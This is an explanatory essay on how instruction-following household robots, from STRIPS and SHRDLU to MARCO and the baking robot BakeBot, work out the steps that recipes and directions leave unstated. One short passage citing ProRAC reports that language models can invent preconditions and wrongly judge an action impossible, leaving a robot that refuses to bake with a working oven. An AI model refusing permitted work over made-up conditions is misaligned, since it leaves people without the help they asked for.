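# Robots that follow recipes and household instructions, and the steps those instructions leave out

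## What must a robot know that a recipe does not say?

A household robot that follows written instructions turns a text meant for people, such as a recipe or a cleaning guide, into movements. Researchers have worked on parts of this problem since the first robot planning programs, around 1970. It has remained difficult partly because people write recipes for readers who already know how to work in a kitchen. The writer describes what is particular to the dish and leaves the reader to supply the other steps, such as putting the flour in a bowl and opening the oven door. A robot has none of this knowledge until a programmer or training data provides it.

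A recipe for Afghan biscuits shows how much the reader has to supply. In *Interpreting and Executing Recipes with a Cooking Robot*, Bollini, Tellex and colleagues gave it to BakeBot, a two-armed baking robot at MIT. The ingredients are 200 g of butter, 75 g of sugar, 175 g of flour, 25 g of cocoa and 50 g of cornflakes. The method has six short steps: soften the butter, "add sugar and beat to a cream", add the flour and cocoa, add the cornflakes, "Put spoonfuls on a greased oven tray", and bake for about 15 minutes at 180°C.

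The recipe mentions a "greased" tray but includes no step for greasing it. An experienced cook reads the adjective as an instruction to find butter or oil and something to spread it with, then coat the tray before putting the dough on it. A robot that treats "greased" only as a description, useful for picking out the right tray, will put the dough on dry metal. This is a latent failure because all the robot's movements will succeed and the mistake will show only when the biscuits stick to the tray. BakeBot's plan for this recipe has no greasing step.

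The baking line leaves out more steps. Somebody has to check that no one has left a frying pan in the oven, then turn the oven on early enough for it to reach 180°C. The door has to be open when the tray gets there, and a cook carrying the tray may not have a free hand to open it. The cook then has to close the door so that the oven holds its temperature. The recipe also omits the step of taking the biscuits out of the oven.

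### Writing an action down

A precondition is something that must be true before a robot can carry out an action, and an effect is what the action changes. A heated oven is a commonsense precondition of baking, one the writer leaves unstated because human readers take it for granted. Greasing the tray is an implied sub-action, which the text leaves out but someone has to do for the stated step to succeed.

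The standard way to write such things down comes from STRIPS, a planning program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971). STRIPS describes the robot's surroundings with a set of logical statements called a world model. Each action has a precondition, a delete list of statements that may stop being true, and an add list of statements that become true. The paper's example is pushing an object from place *m* to place *n*. The precondition is that the robot and the object are both at *m*. The action deletes those two statements and adds that both are at *n*.

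Here is a simplified version of baking in the same notation:

```
bake(tray)
  precondition:  IN(tray, oven) ∧ HOT(oven) ∧ CLOSED(oven)
  delete list:   RAW(tray)
  add list:      BAKED(tray)
```

Suppose the world model holds five statements: the tray is on the counter, its contents are raw, the oven is closed, the oven is empty, and the robot's one hand is free. The planner checks whether it can prove the precondition of `bake` from these. It can prove `CLOSED(oven)` but not `IN(tray, oven)` or `HOT(oven)`, so it cannot apply `bake` yet.

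What it does next is the useful part. The unproved statements become new goals, and the planner searches the add lists of its other actions for something that would supply them. A `preheat` action adds `HOT(oven)`. A `put-in` action adds `IN(tray, oven)`, but it has preconditions of its own, an open door and a tray in the hand. Opening the door needs a free hand and picking up the tray uses the only one, so the door has to come first. Putting the tray down inside the oven frees the hand again but leaves the door open, and `bake` still needs it closed. The planner ends up with this:

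```
preheat → open-door → pick-up(tray) → put-in(tray) → close-door → bake(tray)
```

That one line of recipe takes six actions. A sequence of actions like this is a plan. A plan is executable if every action's listed preconditions hold when the robot reaches that action, whether or not the plan achieves the goal. Only listed preconditions count, and the `bake` action above has none about grease, so a plan that bakes on an ungreased tray is still executable.

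Omissions from the delete list also cause errors. In an earlier technical note, *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explain the convention that an action's description names only what the action affects, and the planner assumes that everything else stays the same. The programmer therefore doesn't have to state that the boxes stay put whenever the robot crosses the room. But if nobody wrote down that an open oven loses heat, `HOT(oven)` stays in the world model for as long as the door is open.

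Fikes and Nilsson keep the planner's description of an action separate from the routine that moves the robot. The routine corresponds to what roboticists now call a skill, an action the robot can already perform as a unit. Knowledge about ovens can go in either the description or the skill. Bollini and colleagues let the planner choose `bake` whenever the oven was empty and the tray was not, with no conditions about the door. The skill included the steps for the door, so the robot drove to the oven, found the handle, opened the door, went back to the table for the tray, slid the tray in and pushed the door shut. A programmer who builds the door into the skill can safely leave it out of the planner's description, but leaving it out of both causes problems.

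Before a robot can follow a recipe in a real kitchen, it must also link the words to the objects and places in that room and to its own skills. This is called grounding. "Oven tray", for example, has to refer to a particular tray on a particular table. BakeBot's builders did part of the grounding themselves by giving the system a map of which bowl held which ingredient. Verbs must be grounded too, and *Cook2LTL* (Mavrogiannis, Mavrogiannis and Aloimonos, 2023) uses a language model to break an instruction such as "refrigerate the apple" into primitive actions that a robot in a simulated kitchen can perform.

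### Six kinds of gap

The things that recipe writers leave out fall into six kinds, and the biscuits supply an example of each.

| Kind of gap | In the biscuit recipe |
| --- | --- |
| Unstated condition | The oven has to be empty before it heats up |
| Unnamed tool | No line mentions a mixing bowl |
| Implied sub-action | Someone has to grease the tray |
| Dropped object | "Beat to a cream": beat what? |
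| Missing amount or stopping point | How big is a spoonful? |
| Step owed after the goal | Someone has to turn the oven off |

Unstated conditions and implied sub-actions are closely related, since a sub-action is often what makes a condition true, but a robot has to handle them differently. It mostly needs to check that the oven is empty, since it usually is, but it needs to grease the tray, which is hardly ever greased already. *Cooking with Semantics* (Malmaud, Wagner and colleagues, 2014) gives the classic example of an implied sub-action: recipes with eggs in them rarely mention cracking the eggs. The paper also covers things that writers assume every kitchen has, such as the ice that a cocktail recipe may call for without listing it as an ingredient.

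A robot cannot use grammar alone to recover the objects that a recipe leaves out, which linguists call "zero anaphora". It also has to keep track of what each step has done to the things on the table. In "beat to a cream", the missing object is the butter and sugar together, which a reader can work out from the previous few words. "Spoonfuls" is harder because it refers to spoonfuls of a dough that the recipe never names and that did not exist until the cook mixed it. Malmaud and colleagues found the same problem in a drinks recipe, where the cook has to pour the ingredients over ice and then shake. The cook shakes a container that the text never mentions, along with whatever is now inside it. In a guacamole recipe, they found that "avocados" first refers to the whole fruit and later to the scooped-out flesh.

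The meaning of a verb can also depend on its object. Malmaud and colleagues point out that garnishing a glass with orange peel may mean balancing the peel on the rim, while garnishing with nutmeg means adding some. The difference comes partly from affordances, the actions that an object or situation allows a particular robot to perform.

A recipe often gives a stopping point that the robot cannot perceive. "To a cream" tells a person when to stop beating, but BakeBot mixed open loop, meaning it ran a fixed set of movements without observing the result. Its builders tried to estimate the batter's thickness from the forces in the robot's joints but failed, so they had it mix thoroughly, at the risk of toughening the dough. A closed-loop system observes the results of its actions and adjusts as it goes. BakeBot did this when approaching the oven, driving most of the way blind and then correcting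 its final position by detecting the oven handle.

Unlike other omitted steps, those that should follow the goal can be skipped without making the task fail. Bachner and Gamliel (2025), in *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, gave two classical planners the task of taking a beer from the fridge, opening it and putting it on the table. Both produced seven-step plans that left the fridge door open. These plans were correct by the planners' criteria, because the goal did not mention the door, no later action needed it closed, and closing it would have added a step. A language model given the same task produced eight steps, and the extra one was closing the fridge.

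It also missed a step. In all three plans, the robot picks up a bottle opener and never puts it down.

### Why nobody can list every condition

Writing more complete recipes for robots, with every tool named and every door mentioned, would work reasonably well for several of the six kinds of omission. A careful editor could restore the dropped objects in the biscuit recipe and name the bowl in a few minutes. Unstated conditions are harder to fix this way because of what John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called the qualification problem.

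McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, starts from an old puzzle in which six people must cross a river in a small boat. A program that solves the puzzle needs facts about boats, so a programmer writes a rule that if people get into a boat on one shore, the boat moves to the other shore, and they get out, then they are on the other shore. The rule is false because the boat may leak or have no oars, so the programmer adds those conditions. Then a critic asks about a diesel boat whose exhaust stack is hit by cow dung dropped by a passing hawk. The example is deliberately silly, but nobody had thought of it, and after the programmer adds it to the rule, the critic will think of another.

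Three years later, McCarthy's *Circumscription* discussed the rowboat more soberly. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Each added condition makes the rule harder to use without bringing it any closer to complete. An oven raises the same problem. For it to be hot, the power must be on and the fuse intact. The tray must fit on the shelf, and nobody may have left a plastic lid on it. A recipe that listed all these conditions would be useless to a person and would still leave out some that a robot needs.

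McCarthy's proposed way out was to stop listing requirements and write that an action works unless something prevents it. In his example with toy blocks, moving block *x* onto block *y* puts it there unless there is some *z* that prevents the move:

$$\forall x, y, s:\ \big(\forall z\ \neg\mathrm{prevents}(z, \mathrm{move}(x,y), s)\big) \rightarrow \mathrm{on}(x, y, \mathrm{result}(\mathrm{move}(x,y), s))$$

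Here *s* is the situation before the move. Separate statements then name the known obstacles: one of the objects is not a block, something is sitting on top of one of them, or the block is too heavy. Circumscription is the further step of assuming that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand. If none does, the program concludes that the move will work. That conclusion is a conjecture, and one new fact can overturn it. (Ordinary logical deduction never behaves like this, since adding a premise cannot undo a proof.)

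McCarthy also considered attaching a probability to each possible obstacle, but he thought this missed the point. People settle on the normal reading of a situation before stranger possibilities occur to them, so they have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. He also noted that everyone agrees a puzzle has no obstacles beyond those in its text, whereas at a real river it is only a guess that nothing else is wrong with the boat. A person reading a recipe at a desk can make the puzzle solver's assumption, but a robot using a real oven should look inside before turning it on.

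Language models can miss normal conditions that nobody states, even on simple questions and despite training on a great deal of text about ordinary life. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) reports a test of seven models on whether someone who wants a car cleaned and is 100 metres from the car wash should walk or drive. The unstated condition is that the car has to be at the car wash. Six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question, and across three scenarios of this type those six answered 9 of 108 prompts correctly. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) shows that Gemini and DeepSeek also advised walking at 50 metres, and attributes the error to the stated distance overriding the unstated requirement.

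*The Model Says Walk* provides more telling evidence by varying the distance. In STRIPS, an action is impossible unless its preconditions hold, so if the car is not at the car wash, nobody can wash it there, however short the walk. None of the seven models treated the condition that way. Compared with a control question about a coffee shop, the car wash question made each model less inclined to recommend walking by a roughly constant amount, and their answers still depended on distance in much the same way. This was also true of GPT-OSS-120B, the model with the good score, though it balanced the two considerations differently.

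Language models can also invent preconditions for an action and then judge it impossible when it is not. *ProRAC* (2025) describes these errors and links them to the qualification problem. A robot with this fault would refuse to bake even though the oven worked.

McCarthy's argument shows that no list of conditions is complete, but not how often the missing ones matter. A dozen conditions might cover almost every evening of the year for one robot with one oven.

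## How much do written procedures leave out, and why do people cope?

If McCarthy was right, nobody can count everything that a recipe leaves out. Several groups have measured a narrower gap, between the number of actions a task takes and the number written down. Their results are hard to compare because each group defined an action differently.

Bollini and colleagues compared what their robot, BakeBot, could do with the actions of a person following a brownie recipe, each of which annotators had labelled. BakeBot started with its ingredients already measured into bowls on the table. That alone eliminated 67% of the person's actions. The robot had a skill for 79% of the rest, and the exceptions were greasing the baking sheet and cracking eggs. It could therefore attempt about 26% of everything the person did.

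The 67% compares a kitchen where the flour is in a cupboard with one where it is already in a bowl. It doesn't measure the share of cooking that recipes omit, because the comparison doesn't take the recipe's wording into account. An ingredient list that asks for 175 g of flour implies that the cook should measure it, but not that they should find the bag and open it. The figure also comes from a single performance of a single recipe, depends on how finely the annotators divided the work, and gives a quick reach for a spoon the same weight as several minutes of stirring. The same paper separately reports that BakeBot's skills covered 67% of 120 instructions from ten *Joy of Cooking* recipes, but the two figures are unrelated.

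### Counting steps against sentences

To measure what a written description omits, researchers need to compare it with a full list of actions for the same task. Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018), in *VirtualHome*, collected such pairs in two stages. First, crowd workers thought of a household activity and described it much as they would to a friend. Then workers turned the descriptions into robot programs by snapping together blocks in an adapted version of Scratch, a programming language for children. Each block stood for one action and its objects, such as walking to the sofa, and the workers had to include every step, even those the description left out.

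The descriptions average 3.2 sentences and the programs 11.6 steps, or between three and four steps per sentence. This ratio overstates how many actions go unwritten, because one sentence can contain several actions. Walking also inflates the ratio, and in the sample program for watching television, two of the five steps are walks.

That sample also shows that missing steps are hard to count because whether a step is missing depends on how the robot does the job. Puig and colleagues say that a person who writes "Switch on the television, and watch it from the sofa" has left out picking up the remote control and sitting down. Their program includes sitting down but not picking up the remote, because the robot walks up to the television and switches it on there. People's methods also varied a good deal. Across 69 programs for making coffee, the longest sequence of steps shared by two programs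 averaged about a quarter of the length of the longer program.

The workers also left steps out, even though their task was to include every one. Five raters judged each of 100 programs and found 64% complete, 28% missing minor steps and 8% missing crucial ones, such as filling a glass before drinking from it. The average of 11.6 steps is therefore probably too low, and the raters overlooked the same kinds of steps as the writers. In one simulated activity, the character looks at the clock, fetches a magazine and uses the toilet without undressing first.

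In *ALFRED*, Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019) worked in the opposite direction, from actions to text. A planning program given complete information about a simulated home generated 8,055 demonstrations of chores such as rinsing a mug and putting it in the coffee maker. Crowd workers then watched the videos and wrote instructions for a "smart robot". The demonstrations average 50 actions and 7.5 sub-goals. Workers wrote one instruction per sub-goal, so each instruction covers nearly seven actions on average.

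The experimenters largely fixed that ratio when they cut the videos into segments and asked for one instruction per segment. Many of the 50 actions are also single paces forward or camera turns, which nobody would expect an instruction to mention. The manipulation steps are better evidence of omission. Heating a slice of potato means opening the microwave, putting the slice in, closing the door, switching the microwave on and off, opening it again and taking the slice out, and a writer can cover all this with "heat the potato". Researchers still use these chores as tests, including seven in *AgentSpec* (2026).

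The short instructions were enough for people. Shridhar and colleagues had five participants control the simulated robot with a keyboard and mouse, using the same basic actions as the robot. The participants succeeded on 91% of 100 tasks in rooms from the test set.

### One dish, several recipes

Comparing recipes for the same dish also shows what a writer left out. *Aligning Actions Across Recipe Graphs* (Donatelli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) includes three waffle recipes, with 3, 8 and 19 actions. The shortest consists of beating the eggs, mixing in everything else, and cooking on a hot waffle iron. Across 110 recipes for ten dishes, the number of actions ranged from 3 to 37.

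Donatelli and colleagues ordered the recipes for each dish by length and asked crowd workers to match every action in a recipe to one in the next shorter recipe. The workers found no match for 31.3% of the actions. Some of these reflect different methods. For example, the cook following the 19-action waffle recipe whips the egg whites separately, while the cook following the 3-action recipe doesn't. Others are steps that both cooks have to perform but only one writer mentioned. The matching was hard even for people. In a sample of 100 questions on which the workers initially disagreed, 24 involved an implied sub-action, as in a recipe that goes from spooning the mixture onto a tray to taking it out after 8 minutes without mentioning baking.

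A longer recipe does not necessarily leave out fewer steps. The 19-action recipe omits cracking the eggs (it only says to separate them), closing the waffle iron and turning it off. It mentions preheating only near the end, in the phrase "preheated waffle iron", so a robot that carried out each sentence as it read it would finish the batter before reading that the iron should already be hot. The 8-action recipe begins with preheating.

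Writers also disagree about which steps are too obvious to mention. One recipe in *A Recipe for Creating Multimodal Aligned Datasets for Sequential Tasks* (2020) has the line "Butter 2 loaf pans and bake 1 hour at 325 degrees", so a cook who followed it literally would bake empty pans. The writer of the matching recipe included the step of pouring in the mixture, but mentioned greasing only by calling the tins or pans "greased". Many writers do spell out greasing. Bollini and colleagues counted 101 sentences in their collection of baking recipes that BakeBot could not carry out, and 17 of them were about greasing the baking sheet.

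Much of what written procedures leave out is a detail within a step rather than a whole step. Malmaud and colleagues annotated five recipes by hand, marking what each verb needed and whether the text supplied it. For 52% of the verbs, the reader had to infer at least one thing from the state of the kitchen. The most common omission was the direct object, which was missing for 36% of verbs, as in "simmer for 40 minutes". The next most common was the location, as in "Remove chicken", which doesn't mention the pot the chicken is in. Five recipes are too few for the exact percentages to be reliable, but dropped objects are clearly common in recipes.

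Ingredient descriptions can also leave out steps. Malmaud and colleagues point out that "1/4 avocado" may require someone to cut the fruit open, remove the flesh and quarter it, and that "orange peel" may require a separate procedure for peeling an orange. The grammar of a description doesn't show whether it leaves the cook something to do. Donatelli and colleagues note that "crushed garlic" can mean the cook has to crush the garlic, while "canned tomatoes" doesn't mean the cook has to can the tomatoes.

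### Why readers manage

The philosophy of language offers one explanation for why writers leave these things out. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) argued that people in conversation normally assume they are cooperating, and broke this assumption into maxims. The two maxims of quantity are to give as much information as the current purpose requires, and no more. He compared this to mending a car. If I need four screws, I expect my helper to hand me four, not two or six.

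Grice was less sure about the maxim against saying too much, since extra information might only waste time. But he also saw that it could mislead, because hearers may suppose the speaker had a particular reason for including it. If a recipe included an instruction to make sure the oven contained no frying pan, many readers would wonder what was special about the dish. It is better to leave that line out for a cook, but how much information is "required" depends on the reader, and a robot with no experience of ovens needs much more.

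Grice's maxims imply that writers should be most likely to omit what they are surest the reader will supply. The most widely shared knowledge about kitchens may therefore be the least often written down, which would make it hard to collect from recipes.

Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, doubted that writer and reader hold the same list of background facts for the writer to skip, as this account suggests they do. She describes an exercise in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had his students write down what two people said in a short conversation and, beside it, what the speakers had understood each other to be talking about. As Garfinkel pressed for more precision, the students found that every explanation needed explaining, and they gave up. Suchman interprets this to mean that the students were producing the background as they went along. She borrows the philosopher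 Hubert Dreyfus's example of a man who hurries out of his office without thinking about whether the floor continues beyond the door, but who will say, if someone stops him and asks, that he believed it did.

Suchman's own case was a large photocopier with a computerised help system, which she studied at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The designers had assumed that users' actions are best understood as carrying out underlying plans. After analysing how people used the machine, she concluded that its insensitivity to their particular circumstances was both a central resource for the design and a fundamental limitation.

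People talking to each other do better, she argued, largely because they notice when something has gone wrong and fix it. In one transcript she cites, a doctor asks a patient about palpitations. The patient says no and adds that their feet sometimes swell. The doctor realises that the patient hasn't understood the word, and explains it. A cook with a recipe has nobody to ask, but can notice mistakes in a similar way. If the batter doesn't sizzle, for example, the cook can tell that the iron wasn't hot.

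### A plan as a program or as advice

Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, distinguished two views of a robot's plan. On the program view, a clever planner works everything out and a simple executive performs the listed actions in order, checking only the conditions the planner specified. If something goes wrong, the executive hands control back to the planner. On the communication view, a plan is advice to a competent reader, who uses it along with whatever else they can see to decide what to do next.

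Their example is a set of directions from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away. The directions take one sentence: left out of the door, to the end of the street, straight across Essex Street, left up the hill, first right. Three people who didn't know the area followed them without difficulty. Yet Essex Street had no sign near the crossing, which bothered the walkers, and a fence forced a detour to the right. Someone counting right turns also had to know that a driveway and a parking lot were not the "first right". "The hill" was clear only because just one hill was visible from that corner. Walkers were also expected to disobey the directions if the street was full of slush or dangerous-looking people.

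Agre and Chapman also saw that checking preconditions would not catch every mistake. Their example was putting your trousers on over your shoes, which violates no precondition and is a latent failure in the terms used here.

Agre and Chapman describe how supporters of the program view answer the complaint that plans need too much detail: the planner can draw on a library of subplans. Each subplan has a contract that specifies what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. BakeBot's `bake` skill is roughly such a subplan, since the planner never had to account for the oven door. Subplans also let an engineer check a plan before the robot moves. Agre and Chapman replied that a subplan must fulfil its contract whatever the circumstances, which makes it very hard to write for a real home.

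They gave less support for their own ideas than for their criticism. Their support came from three walkers, recordings of people playing arcade games together, and Pengi, a program they wrote that played a video game quite well without making or using plans. They had no robot that could take advice, and they called their ideas starting points. The argument continued in *AI Magazine*, where Matthew Ginsberg criticised several systems of this kind, including Pengi, and Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake*.

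If a plan is a program, longer and more explicit instructions should steadily improve a household robot's results, and a large enough library of skills and preconditions should eventually cover an ordinary kitchen. If a plan is advice, extra detail should help less and less, and most of the improvement should come from robots that can look around and work out what an instruction means in the room they are in. BakeBot fits the program view fairly well, but only because people had arranged the kitchen to suit the program. The VirtualHome ratings give some support to each view, because ordinary people can write out most chores to other people's satisfaction but still leave out steps even when their only task is to include them all.

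In 2019, Shridhar and colleagues tested the effect of detail directly by giving a simple neural network the same chores with and without step-by-step instructions. In rooms it had seen during training, the network completed 2.7% of tasks with the instructions and 0.1% with only the goal. It needed the steps spelled out, and this fits the program view because the network had so little knowledge of its own. Even with the steps, it failed nearly every task, often because it had trouble finding and picking up objects, which no wording would have fixed.

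## How did the first instruction-following programs work out unstated steps?

The neural network that Shridhar and colleagues tested needed every step spelled out because it had so little knowledge of what each action required. Programmers in the 1970s wrote that knowledge by hand, which let a program work out some unstated steps. The method is called backward chaining, and it produced the earlier six-step plan for baking a tray of biscuits. The program treats each unmet precondition of the requested action as a new goal and works back to actions it can perform straight away.

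A robot that works backwards from its goal considers only actions that would supply something it needs. It could instead start from the current situation and try every possible action, then every action possible after that. Fikes and Nilsson rejected this approach for STRIPS because a robot may have many actions available at any moment, and the number of combinations soon becomes impractical. A kitchen robot working forwards would have to consider opening each drawer.

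### A block and a light switch

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT, worked out the unstated steps in instructions typed in English. It controlled a simulated arm, shown on a television screen, that could move toy blocks and pyramids around a table. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) gives a sample conversation that begins with a request to pick up a big red block. A green block is on top of it. The program finds an empty space, moves the green block there, lifts the red one and replies "OK".

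The person never mentioned the green block. SHRDLU moved it because Winograd had written a short procedure for clearing the top of an object: check whether anything is resting on it, get rid of that thing if so, and check again. The procedure for grasping handles a hand that is already full. If the arm is holding block B2 when the program needs to grasp B1, the goals pile up like this:

```
grasp B1
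  get rid of B2
    put B2 on the table
      put B2 at an empty spot
        move the hand there
```

The program stores enough of this structure to explain its unstated steps. When the person asks why it picked up a green pyramid, it answers that it did so to get rid of it. Each further "why" moves up one goal. The program was clearing off the red cube to put it on a large green cube, it was doing that to build a stack, and it was building the stack "BECAUSE YOU ASKED ME TO".

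SHRDLU could use its knowledge of actions but could not inspect it. When asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it replied that it didn't know, because there was no example on the table and it could not examine its own procedures. When told to stack two pyramids, it tried and failed. Winograd kept the world this small on purpose because he thought it would be folly to try to give a program everything that a person brings to a conversation.

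STRIPS, the planner behind the wheeled robot Shakey, stored the same sort of knowledge differently. Winograd's clearing procedure included the step of removing whatever was on top. When an action was blocked, STRIPS had to search its other actions for one whose effects would make the blocked action possible, so an engineer could add a new action without rewriting the old ones.

One of Fikes and Nilsson's test tasks was to turn on a light switch too high for the robot to reach. The room contained three boxes. These were the relevant preconditions, put into plain words:

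| Action | Preconditions |
| --- | --- |
| Turn on the switch | The robot is on a box, and that box is next to the switch |
| Climb onto a box | The robot is on the floor next to the box |
| Push a box to the switch | The box is pushable and in the same room as the switch; the robot is on the floor next to the box |
| Go to a box | The robot is on the floor in the same room as the box |

The request says nothing about boxes. STRIPS needed one because of the first row of the table, and needed to push it because of where the box was. Its plan had six steps:

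```
go to box 1 → climb onto it → climb off it → push it to the switch → climb onto it → turn on the switch
```

The first climb is unnecessary. The order of the steps suggests that STRIPS planned the climb onto a box before accounting for the box's position, and then had to add a climb down because the robot must be on the floor to push. Fikes and Nilsson attributed the wasted steps to the search, which tended to follow one line of subgoals a long way before trying others.

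The plan is executable only in theory, because Shakey could neither climb boxes nor work light switches. The preconditions for climbing also don't require that the box can bear the robot's weight, the sort of condition McCarthy's critic would have pointed out. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) addresses the separate problem of checking a plan while the robot carries it out.

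### Directions with moves left out

SHRDLU and STRIPS each worked from a request or a goal, whereas written instructions give a series of steps and leave some out. *Walk the Talk* (MacMahon, Stankiewicz and Kuipers, 2006) describes MARCO, a program built to follow such directions through simulated buildings, and reports how much of its success came from filling in the missing steps.

MARCO had four basic actions: turning, travelling along a path, checking a view against a description, and declaring that it had arrived. Suppose the directions say "Take the blue path to the chair". Before MARCO can travel, the path must be directly in front of it, with the chair somewhere ahead. If the blue path is off to one side, MARCO turns to face it. If the path runs both ways and the chair isn't in view, MARCO looks one way and, if necessary, turns round and tries the other. If the path is some distance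 away, MARCO first travels to it. In the worst case MacMahon and colleagues illustrate, MARCO needs six moves to follow this one sentence.

The grammar of an instruction can imply steps that it doesn't state. "At the corner, turn left" gives the corner as the place to turn, but a follower who isn't there yet has to walk to it first. "With your back to the wall, walk forward" may require a turn before the walk. MARCO treated such phrases as conditions and acted to meet any that did not already hold.

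Six people learned their way around three virtual environments, each with 40 locations, and wrote directions between named places. Another 36 people tried to follow the directions and rated them from 1 to 6. MacMahon and colleagues removed blanks and duplicates, which left 682 sets of directions. They also gave these to MARCO and to versions of it that could not infer certain moves. The table shows how often each reached the right place and recognised it.

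| Average rating of directions | People | MARCO | No inferred travel | No inferred turns | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 69% | 61% | 42% | 32% | 28% |
| 1 to 2.5 | 33% | 16% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| 2.5 to 3.5 | 46% | 36% | 12% | 11% | 7% |
| 3.5 to 5 | 75% | 64% | 46% | 32% | 30% |
| 5 to 6 | 85% | 84% | 66% | 52% | 46% |

Inference more than doubled MARCO's success rate overall, from 28% to 61%. More surprisingly, it also helped with the directions in the bottom row, which people thought were excellent. MARCO followed these about as well as people did, but without inference its success fell from 84% to 46%. Good directions evidently leave out moves too, as Grice's maxims would predict. MacMahon (2007) reports in his doctoral thesis that MARCO reached 88% of human performance on directions rated 4 or better, which made up just over half of the collection.

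Part of the effect may come from the set-up, because MARCO attempted each route four times, facing a different direction at the start each time. A follower that never makes an unstated turn is likely to fail if it starts out facing the wrong way. MARCO also had an easier job than a robot in a real corridor, since it received its surroundings as a list of symbols, such as "easel" and "butterfly", and worked from hand-checked grammatical analyses of the directions. Every version of MARCO had these advantages, so the comparison between versions is more reliable than the comparison with people.

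### From a sentence to a baking action

MacMahon and colleagues expected their methods to extend to cooking, first aid and furniture assembly. BakeBot, the baking robot that Bollini and colleagues built, had to deal with a recipe's gaps at two levels. The upper level turned sentences into baking actions, and the lower level turned each action into movements of the robot's arms and base.

The upper level had five actions to choose from, and the state of the kitchen determined which were legal:

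| Action | When it is legal |
| --- | --- |
| Pour an ingredient into the mixing bowl | The ingredient is still unused |
| Mix | The mixing bowl is not empty |
| Scrape the mixture onto the baking sheet | The mixing bowl is not empty |
| Preheat the oven | The oven is empty |
| Bake | The oven is empty and the baking sheet is not |

These rules include one condition that the biscuit recipe leaves out: the oven must be empty before it heats up. But none of the five actions takes anything out of the oven, so if someone had left a frying pan in there, the rule would have stopped BakeBot from preheating or baking.

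Backward chaining needs a goal, and the recipe text did not give BakeBot one in a form it could use. The program therefore searched forwards through the legal actions for the sequence that best fitted the words:

$$\underset{S_1 \ldots S_K}{\operatorname{argmax}} \sum_j R(d_j, S_m \ldots S_n)$$

Here $d_j$ is one sentence of the recipe, $S_1 \ldots S_K$ are the states that the kitchen would pass through, and $S_m \ldots S_n$ are the ones that belong to that sentence. The reward $R$ is high when the actions suit the sentence. A statistical model computes it using weights for pairs of words and actions, such as the word "mix" in the sentence and a pouring action by the robot.

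The model learned its weights from examples. Bollini and colleagues collected 60 simple recipes from the internet, labelled each sentence with the right actions, and used 45 of the recipes for training. The labels supplied the correct examples, and the program generated incorrect ones by finding sequences of actions that left the kitchen in the wrong final state. Training adjusted the weights to make the correct sequences more probable.

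There are too many possible sequences to score them all, so BakeBot used a beam search, which keeps a limited number of the best partial plans and extends only those. It scored the sentences jointly, because an ingredient that the robot pours for one sentence is no longer available for the next. This is what it produced for the biscuits:

| Recipe | BakeBot's plan |
| --- | --- |
| Soften butter | Pour butter, mix |
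| Add sugar and beat to a cream | Pour sugar, mix |
| Add flour and cocoa | Pour flour, pour cocoa |
| Add cornflakes last | Pour cornflakes, mix |
| Put spoonfuls on a greased oven tray | Scrape |
| Bake about 15 minutes at 180°C | Preheat to 350°F, bake for 20 minutes |

Most of this is reasonable. The robot could not make spoonfuls, so it scraped out the whole mixture as one large flat biscuit.

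Nothing in the rules requires the oven to be hot, so the preheating can't have come from backward chaining, although it looks like the kind of step that chaining supplies. It must have come from the learned reward, presumably because the training recipes often paired similar wording with preheating. An earlier plan for the same biscuits, in Bollini's master's thesis, *Following Recipes with a Cooking Robot* (2012), supports this reading. It attaches preheating to the line about spoonfuls and the greased tray. That plan also leaves out the cocoa.

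In practice, a person preheated the oven, because the software moved any preheating step from the robot's instructions to a list for its human partner to complete before the robot started. The planner had conditions for whether the oven door was open and whether the sheet was inside, but none for whether the oven was hot. If the person had forgotten to preheat it, no precondition would have stopped the robot from putting the sheet into a cold oven and waiting.

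### From a baking action to a movement

The lower level worked much more like STRIPS. Each movement had preconditions and effects written in PDDL, a standard formal language for planning, and a general-purpose planner called Fast-Forward put the movements together. Fast-Forward searches forwards, but it uses the same kind of action descriptions as STRIPS. To pour the sugar, the robot has to grasp the bowl, lift it clear of the others, turn it to a known angle, carry it across, tip it, turn it upright, drop it in a bin and bring its arm back. The recipe mentions none of these movements, but the planner could supply them all because Bollini had described each one.

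If a movement failed, the program estimated the state of the kitchen again and made a new plan from there. In one case Bollini describes, the robot grasped a lump of batter instead of the rim of the mixing bowl. The grasp appeared to succeed, but the lift failed because the software detected a collision with the bowl. The program then found that the hand was empty and planned another grasp. If the program crashed while the robot was holding a bowl of sugar in the air, it could restart and continue from that position.

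When BakeBot had no skill for a step, such as chopping walnuts, it asked a person to do it. It displayed the instruction on a screen and read it aloud, then waited for the person to finish and press Enter. This lets a robot with few skills attempt many more recipes. It doesn't help with greasing the biscuit tray, because the plan contains no greasing step for BakeBot to ask about.

### What BakeBot got right

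Bollini and colleagues tested BakeBot's reading and baking mostly separately. They tested its reading on 15 recipes (92 sentences) that they had kept out of training. Its plan was exactly right for 49% of the sentences and for 4 of the 15 complete recipes. Adding training recipes improved the results, but by less each time.

A recipe counts as correct only if every part of it is correct. With about six sentences per recipe, independent errors at that rate would leave only about 1% of recipes entirely correct. BakeBot got 27% entirely right, so its mistakes were probably concentrated in the harder recipes.

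Many of the mistakes involved omitted ingredients. One instruction was to mix with the hands, form small balls and flatten them on a pan. It applied to all the ingredients in the recipe, but BakeBot poured in and mixed only the sugar, leaving the butter and flour on the table. "Sift together the dry ingredients" caused similar trouble because the program had to work out which ingredients the phrase covered.

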